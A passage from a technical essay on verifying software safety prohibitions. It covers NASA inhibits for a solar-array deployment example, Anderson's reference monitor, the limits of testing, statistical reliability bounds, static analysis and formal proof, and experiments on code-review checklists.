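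The parachutes' arm and fire commands each close one side of the firing circuit, and their bit patterns are very different, so a single corrupted message can't fire anything. But a script that sends "arm" and then "fire" lets a single action trigger both commands, and it easily meets the five-second limit between them. This is another reason the search for initiators has to include scripts on the ground.

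The strength of these protections also varies during a flight. The parachutes have a further inhibit, a power bank for the explosive charges, which an operator switches on in two steps. Firing a parachute by hand takes four steps, but once the bank is on, only the arm and fire commands remain. NASA accepts this because the design switches the bank on no more than 30 seconds before a planned firing, and only in certain modes. A checklist item that recorded "three inhibits" without the timing would overstate the protection during those 30 seconds.

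Having two teams write a check separately helps less than it would if their versions failed independently. With independent failures, two versions that each failed on one demand in a thousand would fail together on one in a million. *Conservative bounds for the pfd*, a paper on the probability that a safety system fails on demand, cites several experiments, including one by Knight and Leveson in 1986, in which separately developed programs tended to fail together more often than independence would predict. Using more than one version still helped somewhat on average. For the solar array, checking different evidence at each switch would probably help more than having two programs check the same break wires.

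### Testing, and starting again after a change

NASA requires projects to verify by test every software requirement that traces to a hazard or its mitigation, according to the *Software Assurance and Software Safety Activity Overview*. Testers use the path analysis to choose which situations to create. For the solar array, they simulate a restart of the flight computer during ascent and check in the log that the motor controllers start up without power. They inject communication errors at a network switch and confirm that the spacecraft's computers still receive the signal from wire 2a. They also run the stored sequences and check that none powers the motor controllers at the wrong time.

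Under NASA's schedule, engineers refine the analysis over three safety reviews, the last of them before the flight readiness review. By then the example project has two late additions, the hazardous commands pwr_ch1a_on and pwr_ch2a_on. Neither name refers to the solar array, so a text search for "slr_dply" would miss both. Engineers would find them by starting from the power feed and tracing back to what can energise it. The team adds the two commands to the analysis and confirms that no new stored sequence calls them.

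That confirmation holds only until someone changes a sequence. Schaeffer and Schmidt note that projects usually keep commands and sequences in tables and update them many times. They call for a new check of every release used in any phase where a mistake could affect safety, starting when the software first connects to hardware.

Even a single satellite can require thousands of checks. The Global Precipitation Measurement satellite, which measures rain and snow, had five hazards, each with three inhibits that software could control. About 50 commands could affect those inhibits. The satellite also had 95 stored sequences, 94 triggers and 153 telemetry points, with an extra layer of logic between the telemetry and the triggers. Checking each command against each sequence would take about 4,750 comparisons, not counting the work of checking what starts the sequences.

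Schaeffer and Schmidt report that a spreadsheet macro did most of this checking. It had about 900 lines and took about three days to write. The macro fully checked four of the project's six independence rules and reduced the manual work on the other two. With so little effort required, there is little excuse for skipping the check on a new release. Someone also has to validate the macro, because an error in how it follows nested calls could make it report no problems in a dangerous table.

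### The reference monitor

A different approach, from computer security, is to send every request through one checkpoint. The best-known early account is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson's panel had to assume that one of these legitimate users might be hostile.

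It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device. The monitor compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. A cell might contain "read", "write" or nothing.

Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism:

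- It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter the checks can get past them.
- The system must always invoke it. If some program runs without checks, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The second condition later became known as complete mediation. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) state the principle that the system must check that every access to every object is authorised. They also recommend basing decisions on permission rather than exclusion, in effect an allowlist, and keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Weissman, who later sat on Anderson's panel, had already described isolating the control mechanism from the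 rest of the system, in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, so that people could scrutinise it for correctness and completeness.

Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware check was not always invoked. The operating system didn't meet the conditions as a checking mechanism either. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify completely, and it wasn't tamper-proof, since several teams had broken into it.

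Anderson was also critical of the usual alternative, in which developers add checks wherever they seem necessary and then hire a team to attack the system. With scattered checks, nobody can tell whether every place that needs one has one. An attack that succeeds reveals a flaw, but an attack that fails leaves the security of the system unknown. (At the time, no known attack team had failed.)

### Many paths or one gate

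NASA's power unit already works somewhat like a reference monitor for the solar array's two switches, and it is useful to ask whether the unit meets Anderson's conditions.

For the power unit to be always invoked, every command that can energise the motor controllers has to go through its state check. If the two late commands supplied power by another route, the check could be bypassed; otherwise, adding them opened no new path. Engineers still have to search for routes around the check, but they can concentrate on the wiring and code close to the switches rather than rely on having read every script on the spacecraft and on the ground.

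Tampering is less of a concern in orbit than on a shared computer, but a faulty software update can disable a check just as completely. The power unit's check must also survive memory corruption.

The power unit only partly passes the test of size. Comparing the vehicle state with one permitted value takes a few lines of code, which a reviewer can read in a minute. But the vehicle state comes from elsewhere in the flight software, and perhaps from the same three break wires. A small gate that relies on a large program for its input is only as trustworthy as that program. Anderson's monitor had an easier task, since it needed the user's identity and permissions, and the report left identifying users to other measures. The power unit's gate can only infer whether a fairing has separated, because that is a fact about the outside world.

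A single gate also conflicts with NASA's reasons for having several inhibits. If a bug makes the power unit accept every command, both switches lose their software protection. Anderson's panel wanted one mechanism because a hostile user will look for any unguarded route, and because people can verify one small mechanism more thoroughly than hundreds of scattered checks. NASA's engineers mostly worry about faults and mistakes, and a second barrier helps a great deal against those if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

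A project can have some of both by putting a small gate on each inhibit and having each gate check different evidence. One switch on the solar array could require the break wires to indicate separation, and the other could require a minimum time since launch. A false separation signal early in the ascent would then close only one switch. The gates also add another way for the array to stay folded when the spacecraft needs power, so the team would have to analyse the must-work function again.

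A project needs a gate more when its engineers can't list the initiators. Engineers couldn't list them on the Air Force's shared computers because users wrote new programs every day. A satellite's sequences are in tables, and a 900-line macro can read nearly all of them before each release. An AI agent that chooses its tool calls as it runs is more like the shared computers. Its engineers have no complete table of sequences to read beforehand, so they have to check each call when the agent makes it.

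## What inspection, testing and proof each show about a blocked path

A reviewer needs evidence that a block works before ticking the item. This may be one person's reading of the code, a log of tests, the output of an analysis tool or a mathematical proof. Each supports a different claim. For the solar array, they range from "a reviewer saw no way for the software to deploy it early" to "no run of this code can deploy it early, if certain assumptions hold".

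### Inspection

A tick based on inspection means that a named person read particular routines, in a particular version, and found no way around the block. Unlike testers, readers aren't limited to the inputs somebody chose to try. Someone reading the deployment code can notice a branch that doesn't check the vehicle's state, even if that branch runs only once in ten years. They can also compare the code with the hazard report and notice that a requirement was left out.

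A reviewer who finds no fault may have read a correct program or missed a fault, and the checklist entry is the same either way. Measuring how often reviewers miss faults requires experiments on reviewers. Inspection also doesn't measure a failure rate, so it can't support a claim like "this block fails less than once in 10,000 commands".

### Tests and coverage

A passed test shows that the block worked on one input, in one version, under the conditions of the test. If engineers send the deployment command to a simulator set to ascent and the power unit rejects it, they have direct evidence that the unit blocks that command in that state.

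There are usually far too many paths to test them all. Suppose a routine has 20 branches in a row, and each can go either way regardless of the others. The number of paths is

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

A program with 20 two-way branches in sequence can have about a million paths. At one test per second, a team could test them all in about 12 days. With 40 branches, it would take about 35,000 years. Each repetition of a loop can multiply the number of paths again. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) rules out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify such systems because they operate in too many different situations.

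Teams therefore measure coverage, the proportion of the code's structure that their tests have exercised. Three measures are common:

- **Statement coverage** counts the statements that ran at least once.
- **Branch coverage** counts the branches that went each way at least once.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)** deals with decisions that combine several conditions, such as "A and B". For each condition, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the outcome.

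All three need far fewer tests than there are paths. In the routine with 20 branches, two tests are enough for full branch coverage, one with every branch going one way and one with every branch going the other. They leave 1,048,574 paths untried. MC/DC is more demanding, but 11 tests can still be enough for a decision with ten conditions, which has 1,024 combinations. NASA's separate code coverage requirement for safety-critical software, SWE-219, requires 100 percent MC/DC.

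Here is a guard for the solar array that reaches full coverage and is wrong:

```
if broken_wires >= 1 and state == "deploy_prep":
    close_both_switches()
```

The rule calls for at least two broken wires, and the programmer has typed 1. Suppose the testers run three tests:

| Broken wires | Vehicle state | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | deploy_prep | Switches close | Switches close |
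| 0 | deploy_prep | Switches stay open | Switches stay open |
| 3 | ascent | Switches stay open | Switches stay open |

The top row alone executes every statement, and adding either other row covers both branches. All three rows together satisfy MC/DC, because the top row differs from the middle row only in the wires and from the bottom row only in the state. Every test passes, even though the typing mistake allows a single wire that wrongly reads "broken" to satisfy the wire check. With the error rates assumed earlier, this raises the chance of a false separation signal from 0.03 to 2.97 percent.

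A test with exactly one broken wire would catch the mistake. Experienced testers try values on either side of a threshold for this reason, but none of the three measures requires it. Coverage also can't detect missing code. If the programmer had forgotten the state check, the guard would have only one condition, and two tests would be enough for full MC/DC.

A reviewer has good reason not to tick a checklist item when test coverage is low, but full coverage is only a weak reason to tick it. The reviewer learns more from the list of test inputs and expected results than from the coverage percentage.

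### Fuzzing

A fuzzing tool automatically generates many inputs, runs the software on each and checks for problems, which in ordinary fuzzing are usually crashes. Checking for crashes is of limited use for prohibitions, because software can break a rule without crashing.

Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) built PGFuzz to look for rule violations in drone software. They took 56 rules from the documentation of the flight-control programs ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, and wrote them in temporal logic with time limits. PGFuzz measures how close a simulated vehicle is to breaking a rule, then chooses inputs that bring it closer. The inputs include user commands, configuration settings and environmental conditions such as wind. To keep the search manageable, the tool first analyses the program to find which inputs can affect each rule.

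PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown bugs, and developers acknowledged 106 of them. The rules it tested were already written down, much like items on a checklist, so these bugs are fairly direct evidence that software can depart from its documented rules in many places without anyone noticing.

When a fuzzer finds a violation, the checklist item fails and the developers have an input that reproduces the problem. A week of fuzzing with no violation is harder to interpret. The fuzzer deliberately searches for unusual inputs, so the share of clean runs doesn't measure how often the system would avoid violations in normal use. The search may also have left out a setting under which the violation occurs.

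Fuzzers for vehicles mostly work in simulation, which can reproduce many of the bugs that occur in the field. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) cites a study of 33 bugs from a robot's field test, all but one of which the researchers could reproduce in a crude simulation. However, they already knew what to look for, so the result doesn't show how many of the bugs they would have found through simulation alone.

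### Counting clean trials

To estimate how often a block fails, testers need trials that resemble real use. Suppose the block fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

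After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate could be zero, but the tests can't rule out about 300 failures in a million uses.

By the same formula, the forty clean gate openings in the robot arm's test log give an upper bound of 7.2 percent on the failure rate. There were only ten openings in each mode, so the bound for maintenance mode alone, when people are most likely to be inside the fence, is 26 percent. Ten openings can't show that the gate's relay works more than about three times in four, though the relay is a simple device and its builders have other reasons to trust it.

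The calculation also assumes that the trials are representative and independent. Ten thousand replays of the same simulated ascent count as one trial if the software does the same thing each time. Trials of an earlier release normally don't count toward the total for a new one.

Testers must also be able to tell when the block has failed, which can be difficult. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To tell which, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

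Some logs record that the monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For a function that must work at some times and must not work at others, a reviewer would want separate counts of false alarms and missed dangers.

### One failure in a billion hours

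Some requirements are far too strict to verify by counting clean trials. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure takes about 3 billion clean hours, or 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously and 34 years for 10,000 aircraft.

The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

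Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examine the ways testers might try to get around the problem. They treat the software as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and fails on each with the same small probability. (If the probability changed during a mission, testers would need even more data.) Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait over a million years for a single failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They think testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

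Even if testers fix each bug as it appears, reaching the target can take too long. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Having several teams write versions of the program and choosing the output by vote doesn't solve the problem either, because testers can't show that the versions fail independently. Two versions might fail together once in 10 million hours, when the expected rate for independent failures is once in 10 billion. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure at either rate.

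Butler and Finelli found one exception that is useful for checklists. A system may be testable if it receives few inputs and testers can run each one quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the same target would take 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli warn that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and that testers also have to check every answer. Still, a gate that opens twice a day is much easier to test than a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second.

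Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. They assume a constant failure rate, testing that represents real use, and an assessor with no prior opinion about the rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

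When t equals t₀, this is one half. So after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of another 1,000, and only a 10 percent chance of another 9,000. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion clean hours has to observe a billion first. An assessor who starts with strong confidence needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that confidence, which needs its own evidence.

These arguments limit what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service, but they don't rule out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Operators could confirm this because so many switches were in use.

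Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They deny having proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though readers have taken the arguments to imply one. They add that cheap computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. With millions of simulated trials, the main doubt is whether the test equipment works and judges the results correctly.

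Designers can also avoid needing such extreme figures from software. Draft British guidance for nuclear plants, cited in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, set one in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure probability that could be claimed for safety-critical software. By the 3/n rule, testers could support that figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials. Other safeguards had to provide the rest of the protection, as the relay on the robot arm's gate does.

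### Adding prior evidence

Later work by some of the same researchers asks how much earlier checks can reduce the testing needed. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the possibility that the software has no dangerous fault at all. Let p₀ be the probability of that, and let q be the chance of failure per use if there is a fault. Then

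$$P(n \text{ uses without failure}) = p_0 + (1-p_0)(1-q)^n$$

This never falls below p₀, however large n becomes. If inspection and other checks justify 99 percent confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, there is at least a 99 percent chance that it never fails dangerously. Inspection can therefore contribute to a reliability claim even though it can't produce a failure rate.

The 99 percent is hard to justify. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level that has any, but it doesn't specify how much confidence to place in software that meets each set. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers for estimates and counting how many certified systems had never failed.

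Assessors also don't need confidence in a system's whole lifetime when it enters service. Flight tests might include 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need confidence only for, say, the first six months with a small fleet. If that period passes without failure, that record becomes evidence for the next period.

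In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate that an assessor needs 82 percent initial confidence that a system has no safety-relevant fault to be 95 percent confident that it will run without a mishap for as long as it already has. The initial confidence needed rises to 93 percent for a future period ten times as long, and to 95 percent for one a hundred times as long, so in that last case past operation adds almost nothing. Their method assumes the worst about everything the assessor hasn't specified.

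This kind of initial confidence is realistic for a simple block, such as the power unit's check of the vehicle state, but Bishop and colleagues don't expect it for self-driving cars sold to the public. It would take 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that such cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than that target would still need 69 million fatality-free miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles in total.

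The choice of prior can matter more than the amount of testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants 99 percent confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies only parts of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000.

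A single failure raises it further, to between 52,000 and 63,000 in total. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after engineers fix the fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero.

### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it, so they can consider all inputs at once. But no tool can correctly determine, for every program and every prohibition, whether the program could break the prohibition.

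The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Take any program P that has no access to the switches, and consider this one:

```
run(P)
close_both_switches()
```

The switches close only if P stops. A tool that could always determine whether a program closes the switches could therefore determine whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

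The theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A real flight computer has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle check them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. The theorem implies that any tool for programs in general must sometimes give a wrong answer, give up or run forever, though it can still give the right answer for a particular program.

Developers of these tools choose which mistakes to accept. A sound tool never misses a violation of the property it checks, provided that its model of the programming language and the computer is accurate. When it can't tell whether a violation is possible, it raises an alarm, so some of its alarms are false. Suppose a tool checks that the switches never close while `separated` is false:

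```
if separated: ready = true
else:         ready = false
if ready:     close_both_switches()
```

A simple sound tool might record the possible values of each variable separately. After the first two lines, either variable could be true or false. The tool has no record that `ready` is true only when `separated` is, so at the third line it warns that the switches could close too early. A more precise tool would track the two variables together and avoid this false alarm, but it would need more time and memory and would still raise false alarms on other programs.

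Before dismissing the alarm, though, a reviewer should check whether another part of the software can change `separated` between the second and third lines. If it can, the switches could close while `separated` is false.

Other tools look for common mistakes and don't report uncertain cases. They raise fewer false alarms but can miss real violations, so a clean report from one of them is closer to a clean fuzzing run than to a proof. The checklist item should therefore record the tool, the property it checked and how the team dealt with each alarm.

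### Proof

In a formal proof, engineers state the software's required behaviour mathematically and deduce that the code meets it. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step. A proof can cover every input and every path, including paths that no tester would have tried.

The best-known example is the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program can use. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that the kernel's C code behaves only as its specification allows. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). A kernel this small comes much closer to meeting Anderson's size condition than the operating system he criticised.

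The 2009 proof assumes that several other things work correctly:

- the compiler that turns the C code into machine instructions
- a few hundred lines of code written directly in assembly language
- the code that starts the kernel and the code that manages the processor's caches
- the hardware

Later work extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors, so it no longer relies on the compiler being correct on those processors. It still assumes that the hardware works correctly, and on a spacecraft radiation can break that assumption by flipping bits in memory.

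The proof also doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel. If the solar array's software ran on seL4, the kernel could ensure that only the deployment program had access to the switches. But if that program contained the guard with the typing mistake, one bad wire could still cause an early deployment. Engineers would need a separate proof that the guard requires two broken wires. Even that wouldn't show that two broken wires mean the fairing has gone, partly because two of the wires share a converter, which isn't part of the code.

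In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini identified two general problems with proofs. First, a proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem. Second, a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They considered this problem more fundamental. Leahy and colleagues also note that for complex systems, engineers often have to verify a simplified model instead of the system itself.

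Proof checkers have made mistakes in the proof itself much less of a worry. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects invalid ones, and that it is virtually impossible to get it to accept a false proof. But in summer 2026, a bug in the checker Lean briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers (Mereja, *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, 2026).

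A mismatch between the description and the real system is harder to put a number on. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Even a modest chance of such an error can outweigh everything else. Strigini (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident rate of one in 10 million flights, but the other 10 percent have a rate of one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand:

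$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the certification was wrong. If a reviewer is 99 percent sure that a proof's assumptions hold, examining those assumptions further is probably more useful than checking the proof again.

Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced a project in which the language model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs were about compiled machine code for RISC-V processors,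 so they didn't depend on the compiler. A separate program, Rocq, checked them.

When Claude found a bug, it could fix the code and prove the corrected version. The project found hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination a fuzzer would be unlikely to try.

The proofs have limits that a checklist item would need to record. They cover single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, in a modelled version of Linux. In Anthropic's example, the proof shows that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No amount of fuzzing could cover every such input, but the proof doesn't apply to larger ones. If the limit had been 1 megabyte, the proof would not have covered the decoder's bug. A team could reject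 larger inputs before they reach the library, but would then need a checklist item for that check too.

"Doesn't crash with a memory error" is also much easier to specify than most prohibitions. It means much the same thing for every library, and the fuzz tests already existed. A rule like "never deploy the array before separation" needs its terms defined first, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the rule was specified incorrectly.

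The table sets out what a tick can mean for each type of evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A named reviewer read the code and found no way around the block | Faults the reviewer missed; how often the block fails |
| Tests with a coverage figure | The block worked on the inputs tried, and the tests exercised a stated share of the code | Other inputs and paths; missing code; wrong thresholds |
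| Fuzzing | An automated search found no violation among the inputs it tried | Inputs outside the search; the failure rate in normal use |
| n clean, representative trials | The failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence | Rarer failures; changes in use or software version; failures the testers didn't recognise |
| Sound static analysis with no unresolved alarms | No run of the modelled program breaks the property checked | Errors in the tool or its model; properties it doesn't check |
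| Machine-checked proof | The code meets its specification on every input the proof covers | Whether the specification is right; hardware, sensors and other assumptions; inputs beyond any stated limit |

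## What experiments show about people working from checklists

Researchers measure how often reviewers miss faults by giving many reviewers the same program with known faults and counting how many each one finds. If only some reviewers get a checklist, the researchers can also measure whether it helps.

### Hatton's experiment

In *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, Hatton (2008) gave 308 working engineers a 62-line C program with about 26 known faults. Each had 30 minutes to find as many as possible. In the controlled part of the experiment, the 106 engineers with a checklist found an average of 13.97 faults, compared with 13.40 for the 132 without one.

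Hatton concluded that the checklist made no significant difference. A 2007 preprint of the paper reports test statistics of 0.055 and 0.063, but the values calculated from its own table are about 0.85 and 0.65. The conclusion still holds because a statistic normally has to reach 1.96 to be significant. Based on the corrected values, the checklist's true effect was probably between one fault fewer and two faults more, which excludes a large benefit on this program but not a small one.

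Differences between people were far larger, with some engineers finding faults ten times as fast as others. An individual found 53 percent of the faults on average, and a pair found 76 percent. If two readers each had a 53 percent chance of finding any given fault, independently of each other, together they would find

$$1 - (1 - 0.53)^2 \approx 0.78$$

The observed figure is close to this, so the second reader mostly wasn't repeating the first one's work. Even so, pairs missed about a quarter of the faults in a program that fits on two pages.

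Results from one tiny program are hard to generalise. Its faults were misuses of C, and none broke a safety prohibition. An engineer who knows C well may already know most of the items on a list of common C mistakes. But nobody knows from general experience that slr_dply_mc_pwr_test closes both of the solar array's switches. A checklist that names this command gives the reviewer information that Hatton's engineers didn't need, so it could help more than his did.

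### Reading in an assigned role

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the code and produces something that person would need. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) compared this method with a checklist in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*. Their subjects were 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany, in three runs of 20.

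The checklist had 27 general questions about C code, such as whether array indices stay within bounds. In the other method, one member of each pair, the code analyst, drew a graph of which functions call which, wrote down what each function does, and compared that with the specification. The other member, the tester, wrote test cases for each function and worked through them by hand. Every developer used both methods, on different modules of 375 to 915 lines, and the groups used them in opposite orders.

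Pairs who read in roles found more faults in all three runs:

| Run | Extra share of faults found by role-reading pairs | One-sided p-value | Minutes per reader with checklist | Minutes per reader in a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 percentage points | 0.007 | 115 | 146 |
| 2 | 9 percentage points | 0.10 | 119 | 133 |
| 3 | 15 percentage points | 0.02 | 168 | 151 |

The first and third differences were statistically significant. Combining the three runs gives a p-value of about 0.001. The printed value, 0.000016, comes from using two degrees of freedom where the method requires six. A typical module has about ten faults, so the advantage is one or two extra faults found per pair.

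Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999) compared the two methods on design diagrams in a later experiment with 18 practitioners, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*. Teams reading in roles found 41 percent more faults than teams using checklists.

The Bosch results don't show which part of the role-based method helped. Unlike the checklist readers, the role readers had different jobs from their partners, wrote down their analysis, and had step-by-step instructions for comparing the code with its specification. No group read without either method, so the checklist may still have been better than nothing. Of the 60 developers, 34 said the checklist was the easiest method to use and 11 chose the roles, which matters if a team has to keep using the method for years.

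A common explanation for the advantage is that two roles overlap less, so the readers find different faults. Laitenberger and colleagues showed with a simple model that less overlap isn't enough. Suppose a reader with a general checklist finds any fault with probability P. A reader in a role finds faults in their own area with a higher probability, P_H, and other faults with a lower one, P_L. A pair misses a fault only if both members miss it, so roles are better when

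$$(1-P_H)(1-P_L) < (1-P)^2$$

If P is 0.5, a pair using checklists misses 25 percent of the faults. If P_H is 0.8 and P_L is 0.46, a pair working in roles misses only 11 percent, even though both members find the same fault more often than in the checklist pair. If P_H is 0.6 and P_L is 0.1, the members of a pair working in roles rarely find the same fault, but together they miss 36 percent.

This applies to any team that divides its checklist between reviewers, as in the embedded-code example described earlier. If reviewers largely ignore the items that aren't theirs, dividing the list can make the review worse. It helps only if having fewer items makes each reviewer much better at checking them.

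### Checklists in present-day code review

Most companies have replaced Fagan's formal inspections with a lighter process in which a colleague reads each change on screen before it goes into the product. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested checklists in this kind of review with 150 participants, most of them professional developers. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which contained two security flaws. The code wrote a user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break.

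Some participants got no special instructions, and the rest were told to look for security problems. Among the rest, one group also got a 22-item checklist, and another got a seven-item checklist tailored to this change.

| Group | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
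| Instructions and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instructions and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction raised the detection rate from 12 to 54 percent, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues report that it made people eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Adding a checklist produced no significant further gain.

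The checklists may still have helped. For the MD5 flaw, the results are compatible with the tailored list cutting the odds of detection by more than half or multiplying them by four. The groups with checklists also did far better than the group with no instructions. A team that never thinks about security during review would probably benefit from a security checklist, though one sentence of instruction might help as much. Each item on a list of prohibitions also serves as such an instruction, because it directs the reviewer to a particular danger.

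The participants' comments help explain why the checklists didn't help more. Some read the checklist only after finishing the review. Others looked at the right line but didn't know that MD5 was weak, and one had judged it a good choice. Four people who found that flaw complained that the checklist wasn't specific enough. Participants could have answered an item such as "Does this code use MD5?" without knowing any cryptography.

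Other experiments have produced mixed results. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) had 70 developers review code with a simple checklist, a guided checklist that led them through the review step by step, or no aid. According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the results suggest that checklists can make the search for faults more efficient. The simple checklist worked better than the guided one on complex changes, and Wurzel Gonçalves attributed this to the guided checklist restricting how reviewers worked. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey, concludes that checklists help in complex reviews and may hurt in simple ones.

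Several of the favourable studies used students. Braz and colleagues cite one by Oladele and Adedayo in which students with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms. They also cite an observational study of real security reports, in which outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability in software whose developers hadn't followed a security checklist. Teams that follow checklists may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of that difference.

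One study provides stronger evidence against checklists than its conclusion suggests. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) asked 20 students to inspect a 156-line program with 18 planted errors. In their raw data, the ten students with a checklist found 33 percent of the errors on average, and the ten without one found 46 percent. They reported no significant difference, but a standard t-test on the individual scores shows that the difference is significant (p is about 0.005). The checklist group also spent less time, an average of 42 minutes compared with 59. They may have stopped once they had answered the checklist's questions, which would be a serious problem in a safety review.

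### The contrast with surgery

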